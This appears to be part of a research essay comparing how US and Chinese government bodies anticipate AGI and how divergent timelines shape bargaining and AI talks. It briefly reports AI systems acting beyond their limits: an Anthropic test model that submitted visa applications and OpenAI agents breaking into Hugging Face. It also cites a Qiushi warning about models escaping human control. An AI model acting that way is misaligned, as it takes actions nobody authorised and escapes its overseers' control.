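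So the CBO's forecast is compatible with the intelligence agencies' judgment about China's goals and with the Pentagon's desire for new models every month. It is harder to reconcile with a confident forecast of AGI by 2029, the latest date that fits Buchanan's remark. Someone could accept both forecasts by assuming that companies would take many years to reorganise their work around AGI, or that the government would keep it for military use. These are large assumptions, and anyone who makes them should say so.

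The estimate from Sanders's staff conflicts with the CBO's figure far more sharply. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so nearly 100 million is roughly 60% of them. Wages make up about 60% of national income. If those workers earn average wages, AI would take over work that accounts for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of income. If AI did that work only a quarter more cheaply, output per unit of labour and capital would rise by about 9%, nine times the CBO's gain. Nobody could hold both as central forecasts unless most of the change came after 2036 or AI was barely cheaper than the workers. But Sanders's staff wrote "could", so they may have been describing a bad case.

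The Federal Reserve asks each of its policymakers for a projection and publishes the median. In December 2025 the median projection for long-run growth was 1.8% a year, with no separate figure for AI. The median is an aggregate attitude in List's sense. Individuals disagree openly about what AI will do to the economy. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would raise productivity and hold down inflation, which supported the lower interest rates Trump wanted. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued the next month that an AI boom was unlikely to justify lower rates. The two could disagree about interest rates even with the same AI timelines, because building data centres raises demand now and the productivity gains come later.

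The administration also has targets far above any of these forecasts. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the Energy Department aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. An official can pursue that target while expecting to miss it, so it is better evidence of what the government wants than of what anyone there believes.

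| Body | Milestone | Date or pace | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's former AI adviser | Systems that fit the term AGI | A couple of years from March 2025 | Forecast |
| Trump's AI advisers, 2025 | AGI | Not imminent | Remark |
| President Trump, 2026 | None | None | Remark |
| Intelligence agencies | Chinese leadership in AI | 2030, as China's goal | Formal judgment |
| Pentagon | Use of the newest commercial models | Within 30 days of release | Plan |
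| Pentagon steering committee | AGI and other advanced AI | None yet; report due 31 January 2027 | Legal duty |
| Treasury secretary | None | Wants a faster response to current models | Reported private remarks |
| Commerce's AI testing centre | None | None | Testing agreements |
| Sanders's committee staff | Replacement of nearly 100 million jobs | Ten years from 2025 | Forecast |
| Representative Ansari | Artificial superintelligence | None; wants a ban before 2027 | Remark |
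| US-China Commission | AGI | None | Recommendation |
| Congressional Budget Office | Higher productivity from AI | 0.1 percentage points a year to 2036 | Forecast |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | Economic growth from all causes | 1.8% a year in the long run | Median projection |

No two rows give a probability for the same milestone by the same date, so none of the pooling rules could combine them. Even the clearest conflict, between Buchanan and Trump's advisers, involves people who never served in the same administration. A rival can therefore learn more from the table about how few parts of the American government have had to commit themselves than about how much they disagree.

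### Who should test new models?

The government's most public fight over AI in 2026 began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from full release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Until then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had been mainly responsible for testing new models. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Within days its staff were told, without explanation, to take the announcement down, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

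Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes a source who called the resulting struggle between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". Supporters of the spy agencies argued that a model with such hacking skills should be handled by the people who knew most about hacking. Representative Jim Himes said it "would be insane not to" give the National Security Agency (NSA) access (Defense One, 2026). Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if spies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the results as a weapon. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought that the intelligence agencies should take part without controlling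 the process, since they know little about some subjects, such as biological weapons.

The dispute is good evidence of rivalry over authority but poor evidence that Commerce and the intelligence agencies hold different timelines, because the arguments don't depend on when AGI arrives. If all the officials had expected AGI in 2028, Commerce would still have worried about losing the companies' trust, and the NSA would still have had the best hackers. The same is true if they had all expected it in 2050, because Mythos already existed.

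The Treasury secretary's alarm is a harder case. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites anonymous officials who said Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system from the risks that Mythos had revealed. The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for what. Bessent's impatience suggests that he expected trouble soon. He might, for instance, have expected criminals to have similar tools within six months, while Cairncross expected it to take two years.

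But they might just as well have agreed on six months. Bessent would have to deal with a failing bank, so he had more reason to hurry, however likely an attack was. The milestone here is a serious attack with existing tools, so we would learn little about when either man expects AGI, even from proof that they disagreed.

A third group, the aides closest to the industry, argued that testing before release would slow American companies. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an order on such testing hours before the ceremony, saying that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed in June cut the proposed preview period from 90 days to 30, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, and Sacks welcomed the change because companies could take part without delaying releases. A short timeline could justify either period, because if models improve very fast, each month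 of delay gives up more of the lead and each untested release is more dangerous. Since Trump's stated reason was the lead, a difference in values seems enough to explain the choice.

Under the June order, companies volunteer their models, and the NSA uses classified benchmarks to decide which need government scrutiny. According to SOFX, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse created under the order, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cyber-defence agency. By August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

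By November, Commerce's centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* in Independent en Español. It had dismissed one director within days of hiring him, and his replacement left after a few months. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

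So a fight over authority can still affect what the government expects. Whoever tests the newest models sees first how quickly they are improving, and the other departments must rely on what the testers choose to share. Because the NSA's benchmarks are classified and Commerce has stopped publishing, an economist at the CBO or the Treasury may have little evidence besides the companies' own claims. Averaging the departments' estimates would then work badly. The president would also resemble the leader in Davis's model, except that nobody has shown that the NSA would gain from reporting dates that are too early or too late.

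### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to bring together the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence that summer, chairs it and leads it with Michael of the Pentagon and two other officials, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. Carter reported that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

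The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027. Some former rivals now have separate jobs. Michael is building a system through which laboratories will warn the government of breaches and other failures, while Clayton and Cairncross run a group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

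It also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and control of AI models. It will not cover timelines, though it is hard to rank these risks without some idea of when each might become serious. In March Trump had made Sacks a co-chair of the council and appointed technology executives to it, including Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The executives know a great deal about how fast AI is improving, but some of them run companies that would lose money if the government slowed it down.

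The Justice Department added another coordinating body on 5 November, when it announced a task force to organise its AI cases and deal with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The force had published no report by the time of the meeting.

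These deadlines work like planning assumptions, so officials can accept them whatever they expect of AGI.

The White House did describe one joint judgment after the meeting. It said that members of the force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government was claiming a single view of what AI could do, on a narrow question that the NSA is unusually well placed to answer. But the statement included no date or probability, so officials could endorse it whether they expected AI to break widely used codes in 2029 or never.

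## Do the parts of China's party-state expect the same thing?

American officials seldom predict when AGI will arrive, and Chinese officials do so even less. No Chinese leader, ministry or military command appears to have published a forecast of when AI will match people. Outside analysts have therefore mostly debated whether Beijing is trying to build AGI at all, and inferred its leaders' expectations from their answers. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials intent on spreading AI through the economy and keeping it under state control. The title refers to the whole country as having one mind. China is often called a party-state because Communist Party bodies such as the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top leaders, direct the ministries, the army and the provinces, which all have different work to do with AI.

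### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Johnson (2025) argues that China has followed one strategy centred on AGI, in which frontier research and everyday use of AI support each other. He starts with a 2017 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, listed general AI models among its research aims. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. The city of Beijing opened an institute for general AI in 2020, with backing from the science and education ministries, and other local governments then set up their own programmes. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to bring AI into every part of the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

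He is right that enthusiasm for AI in factories doesn't show indifference to AGI, since a government can want both. But much of his evidence does not mention AGI. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and he has to treat Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 as a "tacit endorsement". The instructions he cites from the industry ministry concern general large models, and the AI+ milestones are targets for adoption. To show that the party-state considers general intelligence attainable, he quotes the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty but runs a company that sells cloud computing and doesn't speak for the Politburo.

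Other analysts think Beijing mainly wants useful AI in as many places as possible. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the German research institute MERICS, describes leaders who hope AI will help them cope with an ageing population, predict crime and protests, and get people to spend more. A government could have even these ambitious hopes for systems well short of AGI.

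The newsletter ChinaTalk made the most detailed case in early 2025, through a debate between a believer and a sceptic. In spring 2023 the Politburo had endorsed developing general AI. The sceptic pointed out that the industry ministry responded by funding data centres with just 1,024 AI chips each, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The sceptic also noted that the ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered among small clusters that were often underused. ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers believed in short timelines. It also objected to asking whether "China" is racing to AGI, because company founders, investors and officials want different things.

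Some of this evidence is now old. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, includes exploring very large computing clusters. By July 2026, Chinese laboratories were training their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they accessed through partners abroad. Scattered chips are also weak evidence of disbelief, since it may be that nobody had the authority or the money to gather them.

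The sceptics seem right about what Chinese policy emphasises, but it is much harder to infer from that when the government expects AGI. A government that expected AGI in 2060 might concentrate on adoption, where China's factories give it an advantage, but so might one that expected AGI in 2029 and couldn't buy enough chips to compete for it.

### What the Chinese term means

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is usually translated as AGI. *Tongyong* means both "general" and "general-purpose", so the term covers anything from a chatbot that handles many kinds of task to a machine as intelligent as a person. A couple of months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, explained it in the weaker, general-purpose sense, as the opposite of specialised AI, and said that such systems were at an early stage.

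Some Chinese authors do use "AGI" in the stronger sense. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft on global AI governance by a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba, treats it as a synonym for "strong AI". In an interview with China Daily, the researcher Zeng Yi defined AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and distinguished it from superintelligence, which he compared to a living thing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference, gives the laboratories' definition as "smart enough to do human work". That is close to RAND's definition, so the gap between the two countries' definitions is wider among officials than among engineers.

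Many Chinese scientists have a more demanding idea of general intelligence than American laboratories do. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a widespread view that general intelligence needs a body. Zhang Bo, who pioneered robotics research at Tsinghua in the 1980s, expects three stages, in which language models learn from people, then software agents learn from the virtual world, and finally robots learn from the physical world. Many American researchers expect a faster route, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successors.

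Suppose an industry ministry official, a Tsinghua roboticist and an American engineer have the same beliefs about AI. All three know that general-purpose chatbots exist. They think there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do most cognitive work by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that a robot will have the full range of human abilities by then. Asked for the probability of "AGI" by that date, the official says 100%, the engineer 40% and the roboticist 10%, because each uses the term for a different milestone. They seem to disagree, and the average, 50%, is not the probability that any of them gives to any of the three milestones.

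Analysts who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary will also miss some relevant activity. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian thinks this looks much like what Americans call recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), though MiniMax did not use the phrase.

### Xi and the Five-Year Plan

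In remarks published by state media, Xi has called AI important many times without mentioning AGI. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes this point about the April 2025 Politburo session in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of specialists' comments. The official summary did not mention superintelligence or even large language models. It did call AI's risks "unprecedented", which two other contributors, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, say was a first for the leadership, but Xi did not say which risks he meant.

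In January 2026 Xi Jinping told officials at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making" change and compared it to the Industrial Revolution (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). He also warned provincial governments not to rush into new technologies. In July he told the Shanghai conference that China would share AI openly and keep it controllable. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, infers that Beijing does not think a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive. She may be right, but a country that is behind has good reason to talk this way whatever it believes.

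The Five-Year Plan does include a goal to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. Qian argues that this must mean something more than chatbots, because the next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models. This is a good argument, but the drafters could have meant a general-purpose system better than today's large models without meaning human-level intelligence. Johanna Costigan prefers the "general-purpose" translation in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a later collection about the plan. She notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 omitted the term, and takes this as a sign that AGI is a longer-term goal.

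That is the closest thing to an official timeline, but it is still far from one, because an official who expects AGI in 2029 and one who wants to find out whether it is possible could both use the word "explore."

### Ministries and provinces

The industry ministry manages manufacturing, and its 2025 instructions were about putting large models into factories. The science ministry supported Beijing's institute for general AI and has helped with work on a national AI law since 2023, according to The Wire China. The cyberspace regulator licenses chatbots. In 2023, Baidu had to wait months to release its chatbot to the public because the regulator had to finish its rules first. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate saw this as a sign that China was not racing. The believer replied that caution is compatible with belief in AGI, and a regulator that expected powerful AI soon might well be slower to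 issue licences.

The regulator would probably check chatbots for forbidden political content whatever it expected about AI timelines. Graylin found at the July conference that Chinese authorities still cared mainly about content, and that proposals about the risk of losing control of AI were unlikely to interest them. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought that Chinese discussion of safety was beginning to include loss of control. They may have disagreed because they talked to different people.

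Local governments have used the term AGI most freely. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Inner Mongolia ran a competition that drew more than 120 companies. In 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into five fields, including robotics and brain-inspired computing. But the sceptic notes that the details of such programmes mostly concern healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Graylin and colleagues add that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor can serve all four by attracting AI companies, without having a view on when machines will match people.

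### The army's newspaper and the Party's journals

The most serious Chinese military discussion of AGI to have attracted attention abroad is "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", published on 21 January 2025 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper. It was written by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. The essay spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", which the editors defined as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

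Rong and Hu argued that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They considered the argument that better predictions should prevent wars, since wars start from miscalculation, but answered that better predictions could also make leaders overconfident, and that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first. They doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. They ended by urging readers to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI.

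They gave no date. They wrote that AGI was developing quickly but might surpass humans "one day". In one passage they described large language models as a form of AGI, which would mean it had already arrived. An editor who was more sceptical about progress commented beneath the essay that each time people think they have covered 90% of the road to general AI, they find they have barely passed 10%.

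The newspaper's editors check that articles fit the Party's and the army's positions, so the essay's publication shows that officers are allowed to discuss AGI as a revolutionary weapon. It doesn't make that view doctrine or show that the high command agrees. Military writing over the following year mostly covered practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models, and no similar essay seems to have followed.

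Party journals published quite different views of AI within half a year. In June 2026 the journal Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿) published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays on what people need as AI grows stronger. In it, the scholar Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool of production without a will of its own. He thought panic about machines replacing people came from misunderstanding the technology, and warned that the panic could lead to strategic mistakes.

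The November article, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), was much more alarmed in tone. It appeared on the website of Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, and warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop unexpected goals and might threaten human survival. The article directed readers to a longer essay from earlier that month, signed Qing Yuan.

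The China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the danger to human survival in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and some understand the Chinese phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The leadership may have become more worried between June and November, a period in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, or the editors of two journals may have accepted authors who disagreed. Either way, the Party's press did not present a single view of what AI could become.

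Chinese bodies do attach plenty of dates to AI, as the table shows, but not to the arrival of AGI.

| Body | Date given in public | What the date is for |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2017 | 2030 | China as the world's main centre of AI innovation |
| State Council, 2025 | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | AI in use across 70%, then 90%, then all of the economy |
| Five-Year Plan | 2026 to 2030 | Period in which to explore AGI |
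| Industry ministry | 2025 | Data centres with 1,024 chips |
| Science ministry | None | |
| Cyberspace regulator | None | |
| Xi's reported remarks | None | |
| PLA Daily essay | None | |
| Qiushi article | None | |
| Beijing city and Anhui | 2023 to 2025 | Length of local programmes |

The 2017 goal is probably the basis for the American intelligence agencies' judgment that China wants to lead in AI by 2030. Arcesati regards the adoption percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort, so even these may not be targets that anyone expects to meet.

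### Does Xi's control produce one belief?

Xi has led the Party since 2012, and ministries quickly build policy around his speeches. If he announced that AGI would arrive in 2032, they would presumably start planning for 2032. It would then be fair to give China one timeline in a bargaining model, though strictly the timeline would be Xi's.

But he has announced nothing of the kind, so officials can only repeat what he has said about adoption, self-reliance and safety. These phrases are vague enough to fit almost any expectation. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by presenting it as part of the AI+ plan, while academics write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing. This kind of control produces a common vocabulary without ending the disagreement, so a scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and a planner who thinks it is a fantasy can both cite the same paragraph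 of a document.

Censorship and discipline make public agreement weak evidence of private agreement. Suppose an outsider thinks Chinese agencies are equally likely to agree or disagree about timelines. If they agree, she will see no public quarrel. If they disagree, there is still a 95% chance that she will see none. Seeing no quarrel should therefore raise her probability of agreement only from 50% to about 51%. In a country where such disagreements became public 70% of the time, it would raise her probability to about 77%. Chinese journalists also write classified reports for officials, known as internal references, so leaders may read arguments that newspapers never print.

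Government plans and laboratories' statements sometimes don't match. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on exports of advanced AI models, but Chinese laboratory leaders told visitors to the Shanghai conference that they were under no pressure to stop releasing theirs. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not heard about the plan, that officials were still arguing about it, or that the limits were narrower than they sounded. The episode shows that people close to the government can be unaware of its intentions, or unwilling to discuss them, but it isn't evidence of different timelines.

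Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* stresses that intellectuals help to shape Chinese policy and that not all of it comes down from Xi. One way they do so is through Politburo study sessions, where experts brief the leaders directly. The speaker in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks that AGI must be able to cope with physical surroundings and with society, not just process data. Qian calls this the most direct example of such ideas reaching the top. Toner drew the opposite conclusion from the choice of Zheng, because his field is computer vision and not the language models that were driving recent progress. Outsiders don't know what, if anything, Zheng told the leaders about AI timelines.

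Access to leaders doesn't guarantee influence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI. In early 2025 he met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, but the government work report that he reportedly discussed with Li promoted wider use of large models and AI-equipped phones and computers.

Some of the people who advise the leadership also have a stake in the answer. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, runs a state-backed laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that in December 2026 he rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown, saying that "development is paramount". He may well be right, but a leader who hears mainly from laboratory directors is getting advice from people with an interest in the outcome, much as an American president does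 when his science council includes the head of Nvidia.

Research on the Chinese bureaucracy suggests that leaders miss a good deal of information. In a 2018 article, Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen compared internal reports that a Chinese monitoring agency sent to senior officials with complaints that citizens had posted online. They showed that the agency tended to leave out accusations of corruption against lower officials or their associates, but seldom falsified bad news. Tyler Jost, whose *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) includes China among its cases, argues that the institutions that inform leaders best also make the bureaucracy strong enough to threaten them. Leaders who worry about their position may therefore accept worse information.

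A province with an AGI programme and an idle data centre has the same reason to leave the data centre out of its report. Some of this information still reaches the central government, which had become concerned about duplicated projects and unused computing power before Xi warned the provinces in January 2026. But officials can easily count idle buildings, and they have no similar way to check a forecast. If they learned that Xi privately expected AGI around 2040, reports from the ministries might soon converge on 2040, and he couldn't easily tell whether the ministries had reached that date themselves or copied his.

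## What happens to a negotiation when each side holds several timelines?

Trump and Xi can send negotiators abroad while their officials still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The disagreement starts to matter when the negotiators return with a draft agreement, because people who expect AGI in 2028, in 2060 or never have to approve it, fund it or carry it out.

In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with a foreign government while also trying to win consent at home from groups such as legislators, ministries, companies or unions. A government's win-set is the set of deals that would get enough consent at home, and an agreement is possible only where the two governments' win-sets overlap. Fearon's bargaining range is the special case in which each side needs only one decision-maker's consent.

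A government with a large win-set is more likely to reach some agreement. It is also in a weaker bargaining position, since the other side knows it would accept poor terms. A leader can also sign in good faith and then lose the vote at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Each government contained a faction that already wanted what the other countries were asking for, and Putnam argued that foreign pressure let those factions win. So internal disagreement doesn't always hinder a deal, and a government united against the foreign demands might have made no deal at all.

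### What the invented government would concede

Suppose the government with three estimates is negotiating a treaty to restrict how companies build and use very capable AI. Its intelligence service still estimates a 60% chance that AI able to do most cognitive work will arrive by the end of 2030, while its military estimates 30% and its economic ministry 5%. The treaty would cost the country 2 in inspections and lost profits. It would avert a loss of 10 if such AI arrives by then, and nothing otherwise. The rival wants something in return, perhaps access to advanced chips.

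A body's maximum concession is the most it would give up to get the treaty, which here is 10 times the body's probability, minus 2. The intelligence service would concede up to 4 and the military up to 1. The economic ministry's maximum is −1.5, so it would need compensation before agreeing to the treaty.

| Who or what decides | Probability of arrival by 2030 | Maximum concession |
|---|---|---|
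| Intelligence service | 60% | 4 |
| Military | 30% | 1 |
| Economic ministry | 5% | −1.5 |
| Any two of the three | 30% | 1 |
| All three | 5% | −1.5 |
| Linear pool | 32% | 1.2 |
| Geometric pool | 24% | 0.4 |

If two of the three bodies must agree, the military is pivotal, because the intelligence service will accept anything the military accepts. If all three must agree, the ministry is pivotal. A rival that needs a concession of 2 gets a deal only if the intelligence service decides alone. A rival that needs 1 also gets a deal if the military decides alone, if any two bodies can approve it, or if the state uses the linear pool. Under the geometric pool, it gets no deal unless the official who collects the estimates splits the years after 2030 into two periods, which raises the maximum concession to 1.1.

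Putnam noted that negotiators can enlarge a win-set by compensating people at home. At a concession of 1, the service gains 3, the military breaks even and the ministry loses 2.5. If the service gives the ministry 2.5 from its own budget, nobody objects. Compensation of this kind can make all three accept any concession up to about 1.2, which is still too little for the rival that needs 2. The linear pool gives the same limit, because both methods depend on the average of the three gains.

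A conditional concession might satisfy that rival. Suppose the military decides and the rival's leader gives 80% to arrival by the end of 2030. The government offers to pay 2.5, but only if the milestone arrives by then. The rival expects to receive 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which is enough. The military expects to pay 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, which is less than its limit of 1. The two sides can sign because they disagree about the date, so this is a case of spurious unanimity. The payment would also come due when AI had perhaps made the government much stronger, so the rival might doubt that it would be paid. And both governments would need to agree on what counts as arrival.

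### When a short timeline is a reason to refuse

In the example so far, a body that expects the milestone sooner will give up more for the treaty, because the example leaves out any gain from reaching the milestone first. Suppose that the first country to reach it wins a prize worth 20, and that this country has a 60% chance of being first but forgoes the prize if it signs the treaty. If the milestone arrives, signing now means losing an expected gain of 12 to avoid a loss of 10. The treaty is worth −3.2 to the intelligence service, −2.6 to the military and −2.1 to the economic ministry. All three now oppose it, and the intelligence service, which has the shortest timeline, opposes it most.

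If p is a body's probability of arrival and w is the country's chance of winning, the treaty is worth p × (10 − 20w) − 2. At w = 50%, the prize and the averted loss cancel out, and all the bodies value the treaty at −2 whatever date they expect. At w = 20%, the values are 1.6, −0.2 and −1.7, and the service again values the treaty most. Two officials who both put the chance of arrival at 60% can value the same treaty at 1.6 and −3.2 if one puts the country's chance of winning at 20% and the other at 60%.

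An official's AI timeline doesn't determine his position on a treaty. Campaigners for an AI treaty take a risk when they try to convince politicians that advanced AI will arrive sooner, because a politician who expects to win may respond by racing harder. Some American officials talk as if the prize were enormous. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," Trump said in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

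### Does weakness at home help a negotiator?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a negotiator who is constrained at home can get better terms abroad, an idea other scholars call the Schelling conjecture. Suppose the rival now needs a concession of only 0.5, the two sides settle at the midpoint of the possible deals, and the leader shares the intelligence service's view of the treaty. If she decides alone, the possible deals run from 0.5 to 4, so she concedes 2.25 and gains 1.75. If she must also satisfy the military, they run only from 0.5 to 1, so she concedes 0.75 and gains 3.25, nearly twice as much. If she must satisfy the economic ministry, there is no deal and she gains nothing.

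In 1997, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff reached a similar result in a formal model of trade negotiations. A leader can get better terms when her legislature is slightly more reluctant than she is, but she ends up worse off when it is much more reluctant. In a book that same year, Milner argued that divisions at home generally make international agreements harder to reach.

The rival's leader may also face a constraint at home. Ahmer Tarar pointed out in 2001 that most formal models gave only one side such a constraint. In his model both sides have one, and how much a leader's constraint helps her depends on how severe the other leader's is. In the example, if the rival's leader would settle for 0.5 but his generals insist on 0.9, the only possible deals lie between 0.9 and 1. If the generals insist on 1.5, no deal is possible, although the two leaders would have signed anything between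 0.5 and 4.

The historical evidence for Schelling's idea is not strong. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies edited by Putnam, Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, found that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and that it rarely worked when they did. A leader who claims that her legislature would never accept a term has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Dividing a government can also help prevent war, even if it doesn't win better terms. *Self-Containment* (Adam and Sekeris, 2010) models two countries that share a territory and can each buy weapons and attack. If one person in each country makes both decisions, war is certain, because an unarmed country invites attack and a country that arms for protection is then tempted to attack. But suppose one official buys the weapons and another, who cannot be sure what the first has bought, decides whether to attack.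 The second official may hold back for fear of starting a war unarmed. The neighbour then has less reason to arm, and peace becomes possible, provided that neither country starts with much less territory than the other.

Adam and Sekeris tested this on disputes between 1975 and 2001. They counted a country as centralised if its head of state or defence minister was a military officer. Pairs with one centralised country were 80% more likely to have a dispute than pairs with none, and pairs with two were 136% more likely. They report that the result holds after controlling for democracy and for officers' personal taste for war. But an officer's rank is a poor measure of what he knows about the armoury, and military governments may be common in places where war was likely anyway. The mechanism is also uncomfortable because it depends on keeping the person who can start a war uninformed, and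 in Davis's model a leader's ignorance of her own strength causes the war.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments had met about AI before Trump's return to office. In Geneva in May 2024, a team from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department met Chinese officials led by the foreign ministry. China's science and industry ministries and its cyberspace regulator also sent people.

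When they met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold new talks. Bessent said then that the aim would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen. In July, a source told Reuters that China would spend another month on internal consultations over which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical exchanges rather than political ones (Quartz, 2026). Which officials attend matters because, in the invented government, a delegation from the intelligence service would be authorised to concede 4, while one from the economic ministry would ask for compensation.

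The talks took place in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, led the American side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Li Chenggang, China's senior trade negotiator, also attended, and the meeting lasted about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. All of these men work on trade or finance. Reports named no soldier, intelligence officer or AI tester on either side, though some may have attended.

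*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". That puts AI in the same channel as tariffs and soybeans. The negotiators did not necessarily have the long timelines of the invented economic ministry, since Bessent had been among the most alarmed people in the administration after Mythos. But trade officials can offer trade concessions. The most valuable would be easing American export controls, which include the limits on advanced chips, and Greer said the AI discussion had not covered them.

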